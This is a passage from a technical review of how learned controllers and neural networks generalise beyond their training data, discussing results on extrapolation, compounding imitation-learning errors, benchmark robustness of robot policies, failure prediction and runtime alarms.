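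Aguilar and colleagues reply that two smooth candidates suffice for their bound. The sine and the polynomial are both smooth and have short formulas, so a general preference for smooth or simple functions that admits both does not change the bound. Such a preference helps with predictions between the measurements, where neighbouring data constrain the answer, but does not determine how the function continues beyond them. More data can also help here, because measurements from past the boundary can separate two known candidates, whereas under Wolpert's assumptions observations at some inputs carry no information about the function's values at other inputs.

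The reply is convincing about smoothness, but the researchers' sine experiment does not illustrate the point because it has no noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 does illustrate it. With 400 measurements, the bound for the sine and the polynomial is then 53 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Raising it to 99.4 per cent would take about 390,000 measurements.

The objection still has some force, because an analyst who assumed the process was periodic would reject the polynomial at once. Aguilar and colleagues accept that learning needs such assumptions and don't claim that this point is new. They make a narrower contribution by quantifying how far data from the range can help in choosing between two assumptions.

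### Behaviour that the data never visited

A dynamical system can have different long-run behaviours depending on where it starts. The starting states that lead to a given behaviour form its basin of attraction. The same aircraft can settle into normal flight or the flat spin described earlier, and a recording of normal flight may contain no states from the spin's basin.

The Duffing system is a standard small example. It describes a particle that moves with friction in a landscape of two valleys. With x for position and y for velocity, one version is

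dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³.

The particle comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16. A trajectory that starts in one basin never enters the other.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about systems of this kind in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. If a modeller assumes only that the equations are smooth, infinitely many systems reproduce the behaviour in the observed basins perfectly but are wrong in the unobserved ones by at least some fixed amount. Two such systems can agree exactly wherever there are data, in which case e is zero and no amount of data from the range improves on a coin toss.

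A second theorem by Göring and colleagues shows that if the modeller's library contains the right terms, a single trajectory from one basin usually determines the equations everywhere. The exception is a trajectory on which different terms coincide. On the circle x² + y² = 1, for instance, no fit can distinguish the constant 1 from x² + y². But when the researchers removed the cubic term needed for the Duffing system from the library, SINDy's equations were at best correct locally.

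The theorem about unobserved basins proves that wrong models exist, but not that training will produce one. Göring and colleagues tested this by training three common types of model, 50 times each, on four Duffing trajectories from a single basin. The models matched the system in that basin but failed in the other. More data from the same basin did not help, but the same types of model learned both basins when trained on data from both.

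Göring and colleagues then continued training 20 networks that had already learned both basins, using data from only one. The error in that basin hardly changed, but the error in the other rose about twentyfold. They attribute this move away from a correct solution to the shape of the training loss. The correct solution is a saddle point, from which the loss still falls in some directions, and removing the other basin's data creates more ways to leave it.

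Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) found an exception in *Learning Beyond Experience*. They used reservoir computers, recurrent networks whose internal connections are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output layer. They trained one on ten Duffing trajectories that all came to rest on the left. Given the first ten observations of each new trajectory, it correctly predicted that some would come to rest on the right, and where they would stop. Norton and colleagues report similar success with a magnetic pendulum, whose basins are intricately interwoven.

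Their result is compatible with the theorem, since one of the many models that fit the data is correct and a training method may happen to favour it. The Duffing system is also a favourable case, because its two halves are mirror images and a fast particle can swing through the right-hand valley before coming to rest in the left one, so data from a single basin may include forces on both sides. Still, the result shows that a model without built-in physics can succeed in an unobserved basin. An engineer who has seen only one basin cannot tell from the fit whether a particular model will do so.

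### How neural networks continue beyond their data

The data permit many continuations, but neural networks tend to produce particular ones. Knowing which ones can help predict what a controller's network will output, even when the output is wrong.

Neural networks often extrapolate in a straight line. Many are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The function such a network computes is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and beyond the last crease the outermost piece continues indefinitely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a very wide two-layer network approaches a straight line along every direction from the origin. In their experiments, which included deeper and narrower networks, a straight line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the output almost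 immediately outside the training range. A ReLU network trained on lift between 0 and 10 degrees would probably make the same error as the fitted line.

The straight continuation is correct if the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when one input was constant throughout training, even though the target was linear. A controller that observes road friction but was trained at only one friction value would be in this position.

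How a network behaves outside its training range depends on the type of unit it uses. Rocha and colleagues trained several networks on x² between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that leaves this range with a slope of 6 follows the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs flatten at both ends, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, common in language models, are nearly flat on one side and rise in a nearly straight line on the other. The outputs of 14 out of 15 GELU networks kept growing on both sides, because some of their units rose to the left and others to the right.

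Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different tendency in networks that process images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards a constant, which was close to the best single answer a network could give across the training set if it ignored its input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class. The pattern held across eight datasets, but not for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

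Kang and colleagues also examined the mechanism. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, the bias. Training aligns the weights with patterns in the training data, so an unfamiliar input matches the weights less well. Its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output.

Rocha and colleagues argue that the two findings apply to different networks. Straight-line growth occurs when there are few inputs and nothing limits the output. A classifier's outputs cannot grow this way because they are probabilities, and many large networks contain layers that rescale their signals. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single rescaling layer keeps the output of an infinitely wide network within bounds however far the input is from the data. In their experiments, it also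 largely prevented runaway growth in networks of ordinary size. A bounded output can still be wrong, and Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant in some ways more dangerous than an obvious runaway value, because people are less likely to suspect it.

If a controller's network reverted to a constant output on unfamiliar inputs, that constant would depend on how the network was trained. For a network trained to imitate demonstrations with a squared-error loss, it would be the average of the demonstrated commands. A car trained this way on equal numbers of left and right bends would steer straight ahead on an unfamiliar road, even in a bend.

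Kang and colleagues propose choosing the training objective so that the best constant output is a cautious action. They let a classifier abstain for a reward of 0, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −4 for a wrong one. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class would earn −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. The method worked well in their image classification tests. It is harder to apply to a controller whose plant has no safe constant command. For example, no single elevator position both holds an aircraft in level flight and recovers it from a stall.

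## Distribution shift that the controller itself causes

In most of the experiments in the previous section, an experimenter chose the network's inputs. In a closed loop, a controller's own errors can also take it outside its training regime. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a good driver who always stays near the middle of the lane. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge. The recordings contain no examples from there, so the next error is likely to be larger.

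*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) mentions other shifts that come from outside the controller, such as a robot whose mass differs from the simulated one, noisy sensors and changed lighting. An engineer can describe such changes before training and prepare for them by domain randomization, which means training across many simulated values of mass, sensor noise and lighting. But nobody can list in advance the states that a controller's own errors will lead to, because those states depend on what the controller learns.

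One way to distinguish shift caused by the controller from shift caused by its environment is to let the expert control the same plant in the same conditions. If the expert stays in familiar states and the learned controller does not, the controller is causing the shift. Run-time alarms may detect the drift once it has begun, but imitation learning theory can be used to estimate beforehand how much it could degrade performance.

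### How small errors compound

Suppose that a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the car is off the road. On the states that the expert visits, the learned controller picks a different action from the expert at an average rate e. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell that the learned controller's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

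T²e.

Until its first mistake, the controller has acted exactly like the expert and so has met the expert's states. Its chance of making a first mistake at step t is therefore at most its error rate at that step on the expert's states. After the mistake, it may be somewhere unfamiliar and incur the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T. The error rates over all the steps sum to Te, so the expected added cost is at most T times Te, or T²e.

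With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the extra cost would be Te, or 0.1. The extra cost can reach 10 if all the errors fall on the first step, because the controller then goes wrong at the start in 10 per cent of runs and incurs an extra cost of 100 in each. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the same argument gives a limit of about 5.

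Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example in which each output depends on the one before. A mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake reverses it. With the same error rate and length, their formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong outputs. A test that supplied the correct previous output at each step would show an average of 0.1.

The bound describes the worst case, and in many tasks mistakes do less damage. Let m be the largest extra cost that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learned controller's error rate is e on the states that it visits itself, its total extra cost is at most mTe. We can prove this by starting with the expert in control of every step and handing the steps to the learned controller one at a time. Each handover adds cost only when the two disagree, and then at most m. If the expert can recover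 within a few steps, m is small. With m = 5, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.5. If a mistake is irrecoverable, as when a car goes over a cliff, m can be as large as T, and the bound is T²e again.

### Collecting labels where the learned controller goes

The second bound needs a low error rate on the states the learned controller visits, which training on demonstrations alone does not ensure. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to achieve it. The expert first demonstrates the task, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains a controller on the demonstrations. The engineer then runs this controller and asks the expert for the right action in each state it visited. The engineer adds these answers to the earlier data, and the algorithm trains a new controller on the combined set. After several rounds, the engineer keeps the controller that performs best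 in validation.

DAgger guarantees that some controller in the sequence has an extra cost of at most mTe′ plus a term that does not grow with T. Here e′ is the average error of the best single controller, chosen in hindsight, on the states from all the rounds. It may be larger than e, because one controller has to handle both the expert's states and the messier ones that earlier controllers reached. If the network is too simple to handle both, extra rounds will not help.

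The guarantee also assumes that the learning algorithm has no regret, meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best controller in hindsight. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to mT, even with unlimited runs in each round. The expert must be able to label states reached under another controller, and the plant must survive being run by an unfinished controller. Both requirements are easy to meet in a video game but harder in an aircraft.

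Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A linear controller steered using a small version of the screen image, and a person supplied the steering labels. When trained only on the person's laps, the controller did not improve with more data, since the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. A lap is about 1,000 steps, so this was far fewer rounds than one would expect from the proof.

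The reason for the improvement was clearer in a *Super Mario Bros.* simulator. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A controller trained on the expert's play often ended up pressed against an obstacle, a position absent from the data, and got stuck there. DAgger added that position to the data, along with the expert's actions for getting out of it.

### When actions are continuous

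The T²e bound counts any difference from the expert's action as a mistake. This works for actions like pressing a button, but a network that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. Its error rate is then 1 and the bound is T², more than the largest possible cost. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures how far the two actions differ and analyzes how much the closed loop can amplify the difference.

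The main result concerns plants that seem easy to control. The plant and the expert are smooth and deterministic. The plant is exponentially stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, so the effect of any disturbance shrinks at least geometrically. The learning algorithm is given only the expert's demonstrations, not the plant's equations, and it cannot run experiments or query the expert further.

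The result also restricts the learned controller. Its command must depend only on the present state and vary smoothly with it, and any randomness in the command must be the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues call such a controller simple. They prove that there are families of problems in which an algorithm can reach an error of order ε on the expert's states, yet any algorithm that returns simple controllers has, on at least one member of the family, an expected extra cost of at least

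c × min(1.05ᵀε, 1/(ML²)).

The constant c does not depend on T or on the number of demonstrations. L limits how steeply the controller's average command changes with the state, and M limits how sharply it bends, so the controller's smoothness sets the level at which the exponential growth stops.

1.05ᵀ grows by a factor of about 131 over 100 steps. In one version of the construction, with a six-dimensional state, ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations. Offsetting 100 extra steps would then take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

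At the centre of the proof are two plants that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. With one choice of numbers, the state has two coordinates, p and q, and the next value of p is

1.4p + 0.6q + u in plant A, and −0.9p + 0.6q + u in plant B.

Each expert keeps p at zero by commanding u = −0.6q. As long as p is zero, the two plants and their experts behave identically. If p is not zero, the expert for plant A adds −1.4p to the command and the expert for plant B adds 0.9p, but the demonstrations near the target never include a state with nonzero p.

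A learned controller makes small errors elsewhere that leave p slightly off zero. It responds with a command ap, where a is a single number because a smooth controller is nearly linear close to zero. Each step then multiplies p by 1.4 + a in plant A or by −0.9 + a in plant B. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives 1.15 and −1.15, so the error grows by 15 per cent per step in either plant and more than a thousandfold in 50 steps. Issuing no command would be safe, because p and q also interact through the second equation and this interaction stabilizes plant A, but copying the expert's −0.6q cancels the interaction.

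Simchowitz and colleagues trained controllers on a system built from this idea. As training continued, the error on held-out expert data fell while the error in operation rose. Random commands did better than every learned controller because the plant was stable without control. The experiment shows that a better test score does not guarantee better performance in operation. It does not show how often real robots have this problem, because the researchers designed the system to be difficult.

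When the plant may be unstable without control, they prove a stronger result, with growth of 2ᵀ up to a fixed cap. It applies to every algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, including those that return controllers with memory. The number of state dimensions the proof needs grows only with the logarithm of T.

### Proposed remedies

Both results have exceptions. A controller with memory could use p's response to its first commands to determine whether it is controlling plant A or plant B. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that imitation with a simple controller avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the plant and the demonstrations are spread smoothly enough over the surrounding states.

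Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that roboticists already use. One is action chunking, in which the controller observes the state, outputs a sequence of commands and carries out several of them before observing it again. If the plant is stable on its own, earlier errors shrink during each sequence, and long enough sequences keep errors from compounding exponentially. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast inner controller tracks whatever positions the network commands. However, the network cannot respond to a disturbance until the sequence ends.

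For plants that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. In the two-plant example, the noise would move p away from zero, and the expert's response would identify the plant. The proof assumes the expert can bring the system back after such disturbances.

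Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds of expert labelling, as in DAgger, are unnecessary in theory. Their simulations partly support this. On a running two-legged model, sufficiently strong noise did about as well as the iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse, which they attribute to poor runs by the learned controllers. DAgger can still be useful, however, because noisy demonstrations show only how the expert corrects small deviations. A large deviation, such as Mario standing against a wall, might never occur in them.

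### Model errors that feedback hides or magnifies

Engineers often design a controller from a fitted model of the plant. How accurate the model needs to be depends on the feedback. Ben Recht's lecture post *Small World Models* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026) describes plants that differ in open loop but match under feedback, and plants that do the reverse.

Suppose one plant follows x → 1.1x + u and another follows x → 0.6x + 0.5u. After a single push of u = 1 from rest, x passes 100 within 50 steps in the first plant and decays toward zero in the second. Under the feedback rule u = −x, both become x → 0.1x. The plants are then observationally equivalent, so an engineer who used the wrong model could not detect the error from data collected under this controller. If the controller changes to u = −3x, the plants behave differently again. The first becomes x → −1.9x, which diverges, and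 the second becomes x → −0.9x, which settles.

Two plants that respond almost identically to a constant command can behave very differently under feedback. An example is the plant x → 0.9x + 0.1u and a copy in which each command arrives one step late. If both start from rest and receive a constant command of 1, x rises towards 1 in each, and the two never differ by more than 0.1. Under the feedback rule u = −15x, the plant without the delay becomes x → −0.6x and settles quickly, while the delayed plant oscillates, with swings that grow by about 22 per cent per step. The weaker rule u = −5x stabilises both, so the same model error causes instability only under the stronger rule. The X-15's high gain combined with delay in a similar way.

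A small open-loop prediction error therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to design with. In the Theory of Computing Report post, Recht doubts that such extreme mismatches are common in small robots, though he makes an exception for complex aerospace systems. He advises engineers to account for the delays and noise between a command and its effect, since these matter once the loop is closed.

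### A dynamics model under a new controller

A model fitted to data from one controller may fail under another, even if the plant stays the same. Agudelo-España, Zadaianchuk and colleagues measured this on a three-joint robot arm in *A Real-Robot Dataset for Assessing Transferability of Learned Dynamics Models* (2020). They recorded the arm as controllers moved it along mixtures of sine waves, either slow or fast, in the left part of its workspace or across all of it. They trained models on slow movements on the left, then tested them on new recordings of the same kind and on the other three combinations. The models predicted the arm's motion from one millisecond to one second ahead.

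Every method had a much larger error under the new controllers. Part of the increase probably came from faster and larger movements, which are harder to predict in any case. The change in ranking is more informative, since all the methods were tested on the same movements. Neural networks ranked best on data from the training controllers, but a linear model that used the last ten observations ranked best on data from the new controllers. Simpler models generally rose in the ranking relative to flexible ones.

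An engineer who chose the model with the lowest ordinary test error would therefore have chosen the wrong one for designing a new controller. Validating the model on the new controller's data would help, but Agudelo-España and colleagues point out that nobody knows at training time which controller will later use the model.

The study gives no general reason to prefer physical models either. The researchers also fitted the standard equations for rigid moving parts, estimating quantities such as inertia and friction from the data. These models were perfect in the simulator, which used the same kind of equations, but very poor on the real arm. The researchers think the equations probably omitted effects in the motors. Adding these effects might have improved the predictions considerably, but they did not try it.

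### Starting states that training never included

The states that a controller reaches by itself can also help it generalise. In reinforcement learning, a controller still in training reaches states that nobody selected, and training can then improve its response to them. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, examine when this lets a controller handle starting states that training never included. Policy gradient repeatedly adjusts a controller's parameters in the direction that lowers the cost. In linear-quadratic control, the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic, here the sum of squared distances from a target at zero.

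The state follows x → Ax + Bu, and the controller commands u = Kx, where A, B and K are matrices. Razin and colleagues assume that the training objective does not penalize commands, that commands can move the state in any direction, that K is zero when training begins, and that the initial states used in training do not span the state space. Infinitely many controllers then minimize the training objective. They issue the same commands from those initial states but can differ arbitrarily in directions at right angles to them.

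Policy gradient changes K only in directions the system has visited during training. Suppose the state has two coordinates and changes only when a command moves it. If training always starts at (1, 0), every state it visits lies on the horizontal axis. The controller learns to cancel horizontal displacement, but its response to vertical displacement stays at its initial value of zero. When the system starts at (0, 1), the controller therefore does nothing, even though its training cost is the lowest possible.

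The outcome changes if the plant itself moves the state into new directions. Razin and colleagues analyse a plant that passes the value of each coordinate on to the next, so a single start visits every axis even before training. They compare the trained controller with one that is optimal on the training start and does nothing in other directions. With five coordinates, the trained controller's excess cost from unseen directions is at most 64 per cent of the other controller's for runs of 5 steps, and at most 2.6 per cent for runs of 45 steps.

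For plants with random matrices, the proof shows only that the first training step helps on average. The guaranteed improvement is very small, about 0.01 per cent with five coordinates and runs of two steps. The experiments found much larger gains after full training, so the proof probably understates the effect.

Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to hold a simulated pendulum upright and to bring a simulated quadcopter to a target position. An untrained network gives commands close to zero, so the pendulum and the quadcopter fell at first, and training therefore included states below their starting points. The trained controllers succeeded almost perfectly from lower positions that had never been used as starting points in training. The quadcopter controller's performance depended on how far the new starting position was from those used in training.

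To check that the tasks did not force this result, the researchers changed the training objective to reward failure from the unseen starts. The resulting controllers still did well from the original starts but failed from the unseen ones. Good performance from the original starts would therefore not distinguish these controllers from the successful ones. The states visited during training would give some indication of where ordinary policy gradient is likely to succeed.

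## Predictions fitted to observed behaviour: success rates and run-time alarms

To fit a rule that predicts how well a controller will perform in new conditions, an engineer needs a quantity that can be measured beforehand and has correlated with past success. The easiest to obtain is the controller's score in familiar conditions.

### Accuracy on the line

For image classifiers, that score can be an excellent guide. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested the models on held-out data from the training distribution and on data from other distributions. For many pairs of distributions, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line,

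Φ⁻¹(accuracy outside) = a·Φ⁻¹(accuracy inside) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98 to 99 per cent becomes a larger step than a rise from 50 to 51. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90 per cent accuracy inside the training regime would have 78 per cent outside it, and one with 98 per cent inside would have 94 per cent outside.

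Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the fitted line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in transformed accuracy on new photographs gathered by a similar procedure. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98 per cent. On CIFAR-10, longer training, more data or different settings moved models along the line but rarely off it.

Where the line holds, two models with the same score inside the training distribution have nearly the same score outside it. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with matching scores inside the distribution scored differently on their stress tests, and Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the line. One was Camelyon17, a task in which a model detects tumours in tissue images and is then tested on images from a new hospital. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere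 from about 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 95 per cent on the new one. Large differences remained after the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause.

Fitting a and b requires test results from many models in the new conditions. The line can then predict how the next model will do in those conditions, but it cannot predict the effect of a shift that nobody has tested. Scores inside the training distribution are also not enough to tell whether a given shift will produce a line.

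### High scores that did not carry over

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle in a basket. Developers use it to compare vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for barely visible changes in where the objects start. A success rate above 90 per cent on LIBERO therefore describes behaviour inside the training regime.

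*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models under seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates (%) of five of these models under three of the changes.

| Model | Original tasks | Moved camera | Different starting pose of the arm | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 92.5 |
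| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 80.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 67.7 |

A model's score on the original tasks partly predicts how it will rank in changed conditions. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the original and changed scores is about 0.85 for backgrounds, 0.59 for the camera and 0.49 for the starting pose, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But the original score is a poor guide to the size of the drop. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA differ by 2 points on the original tasks and by 55 when the camera moves. π0-fast did best with a moved camera but was eighth of the ten on the original tasks.

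Part of the difference comes from the hardware. The experimenters moved only the external camera, and a camera on the robot's wrist still shows the object at close range. When they blacked out the external view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials. Knowing which cameras a controller used would have given an engineer a better basis for predicting its robustness to a moved camera than knowing only its score.

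A controller's score can also stay fairly stable when its instructions are reworded even if it doesn't understand them, so a stable score can lead to wrong predictions about how it will respond to a different request. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only about 16 points. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

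Zhou and colleagues saw something similar with positions. After they removed the bottle from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. They also moved objects by increasing amounts. For π0 and an older model called OpenVLA, success fell sharply to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 simulator units, while the stronger π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. Reaching for a remembered place would explain such a threshold, because the arm can succeed only while the object is still within the gripper's reach.

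Newer models have lost much less performance. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 98.2 per cent of the original tasks and 87.8 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus trials overall. With a different starting pose it succeeded in 96.2 per cent, whereas none of the ten earlier models exceeded 50.3 per cent. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements remain difficult. Models that scored near 98 per cent on the original tasks have had both severe and mild losses, which is a reason to report the loss itself. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) does this by comparing each controller with its own performance in unaltered scenes.

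### Predicting success from edited images

A better predictor needs information about both the new condition and the particular controller. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, obtain this without running the robot in the new condition. Their method, RoboART, works as follows for a controller that grasps objects on a table:

1. The engineer names a change, such as blue light, a person near the table or a different table height.
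2. An image-editing model applies the change to camera images from the start of ordinary episodes held out of training. It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects all four. The experiments used 100 edited images for each change.
3. The controller's own network turns each edited image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. RoboART measures how far this embedding lies from its nearest neighbours among the embeddings of ordinary training images.
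4. Every image beyond a threshold distance counts as an anomaly. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of anomalies.

RoboART sets the threshold from the controller's known success rate. The controllers in the experiments succeeded in about 65 per cent of ordinary trials, so the threshold marks about 35 per cent of ordinary images as anomalies. Those images need not be the ones that lead to failure. The setting only makes the formula correct on average in familiar conditions. If 90 of the 100 edited images lie beyond the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10 per cent.

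Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART's predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot, using two controllers of different design and twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person standing close by and a changed table height. Predicted and observed success rates differed by an average of 0.10 for one controller and 0.19 for the other, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65 to about 10 per cent, while the person made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the height change would reduce success more than the person would. An engineer might have guessed the reverse, because the training data already varied the objects' positions on the table.

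The researchers describe the gaps as roughly what noise would produce with about 20 trials per condition. That explanation is convincing for the gap of 0.10 but less so for the gap of 0.19. If the true success rate is 0.5, the rate observed in 20 trials is off by 0.09 on average, and by less if the true rate is closer to 0 or 1. A perfect predictor would therefore have shown an average gap of at most about 0.09, so much of the 0.19 gap is probably the method's own error.

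An average error of 0.19 is small enough to distinguish a condition with 10 per cent success from one with 65 per cent, but too large to distinguish 60 per cent from 70 or to certify that a robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts. The error will be larger than 0.19 in some conditions.

Predictions with errors of this size can still help decide where to collect more training data. Majumdar and colleagues gathered about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success rates and continued training one controller on them. Its success rate in those conditions rose by a factor of 2 to 7. It also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 under other lights and backgrounds, for which they had collected no new data. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from picking the worst conditions and how much came from more varied data in general.

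RoboART examines only the first image of an episode, so it cannot detect errors that compound later or a heavier object that looks the same as before. The assumption that an unusual image means failure may be weaker than the image editing, which does not seem to be the main source of error. When the researchers used real first images from the changed scenes, the average gaps were 0.20 and 0.21, although they had only about a fifth as many images.

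### Running the controller inside a video model

A predictor can avoid that assumption by running the controller through a whole simulated episode. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots. The fine-tuned model takes the current camera images and a sequence of arm poses and predicts the images that would follow. The controller takes these predicted images as input and outputs its next movements, and the video model then predicts the result. The video model is therefore a data-fitted model of the plant, running in a closed loop with the actual controller, so the controller's errors can build up over an eight-second episode.

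To create a new condition, an image editor alters the view from above, and another fine-tuned version of Veo generates matching views for the other three cameras. People then watch the resulting videos and mark each as a success or failure.

The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, the video model ranked eight versions of a Gemini Robotics controller accurately. For five of these versions, they also recreated the edited scenes with real objects. They laid a coloured cloth behind the objects, added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or had the robot handle an object it had not encountered before.

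For the strongest controller, the video model predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the new object most. The real trials largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates across the kinds of change. Any conditions the model misordered had similar real success rates. The correlation is uncertain despite the number of trials, because it compares only four kinds of change. Four unrelated pairs of normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7 per cent of the time.

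Choromanski and colleagues also compared the five controllers under each kind of change. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly for the cloth and for both sizes of toy. New objects hurt performance most. All five controllers did badly with them and so were harder to tell apart, which made the video model least useful for choosing a controller under this change.

Predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones in both familiar and changed scenes. An engineer could use the model to rank controllers or conditions, but would need some real trials to turn its scores into success rates.

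The videos also show how the controller fails. The simulated robot reached for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, and it shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The researchers staged the laptop scene with real props and saw the same behaviour. They do not report how many predicted dangers the real robot failed to reproduce, so it is unclear how often such warnings are false.

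The video model has its own training regime. It has difficulty simulating contact between the gripper and small objects, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere in its videos. If it makes such a mistake with an unfamiliar object, a viewer may blame the controller for a failure that occurred only in the simulation.

### Rare failures among many familiar cases

A few hundred trials give little information about a failure that happens once in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for chatbots, which developers test on perhaps a thousand queries before millions of people use them. If every test answer is harmless, a simple failure count is zero and gives no basis for extrapolation.

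The researchers therefore measure something continuous. For each query they estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer, which may be tiny without being zero. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p, and fit the straight line

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = Aψ + B

to the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values, gives a reason to expect this form at the upper end of many distributions. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 10,000 or one in 100,000 should exceed.

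Suppose the fitted line gives a worst probability of 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the exponent by a third, so the forecast is about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.017 for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the observed value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by much more than that. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a normal curve fitted to all the scores.

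The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. It can extrapolate to a larger number of such queries, but if users find a new way of phrasing their requests, the fitted line no longer applies. A robotics engineer could in principle use the same approach to forecast the worst of 100,000 scenes in one warehouse, but not the effect of moving the robot to another warehouse. The measurements would also take more work, because estimating a robot's probability of failing in one specific scene requires many repeated runs, while a language model's probability of giving one specific answer can be computed in a single calculation.

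### Alarms during operation

An engineer who cannot foresee the conditions a controller will meet can still monitor each run for warning signs of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that does this for controllers that learn by imitation and choose their movements by random sampling. It needs recordings of successful runs but no examples of failure.

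One of FIPER's two signals measures how unfamiliar the observations are. It uses a network with random, fixed weights and a second network trained to copy the first one's output on observations from successful runs. The two outputs match closely only for observations similar to those, so the difference between them indicates novelty. Both networks take the controller's embedding of the camera images as input, which RoboART also uses.

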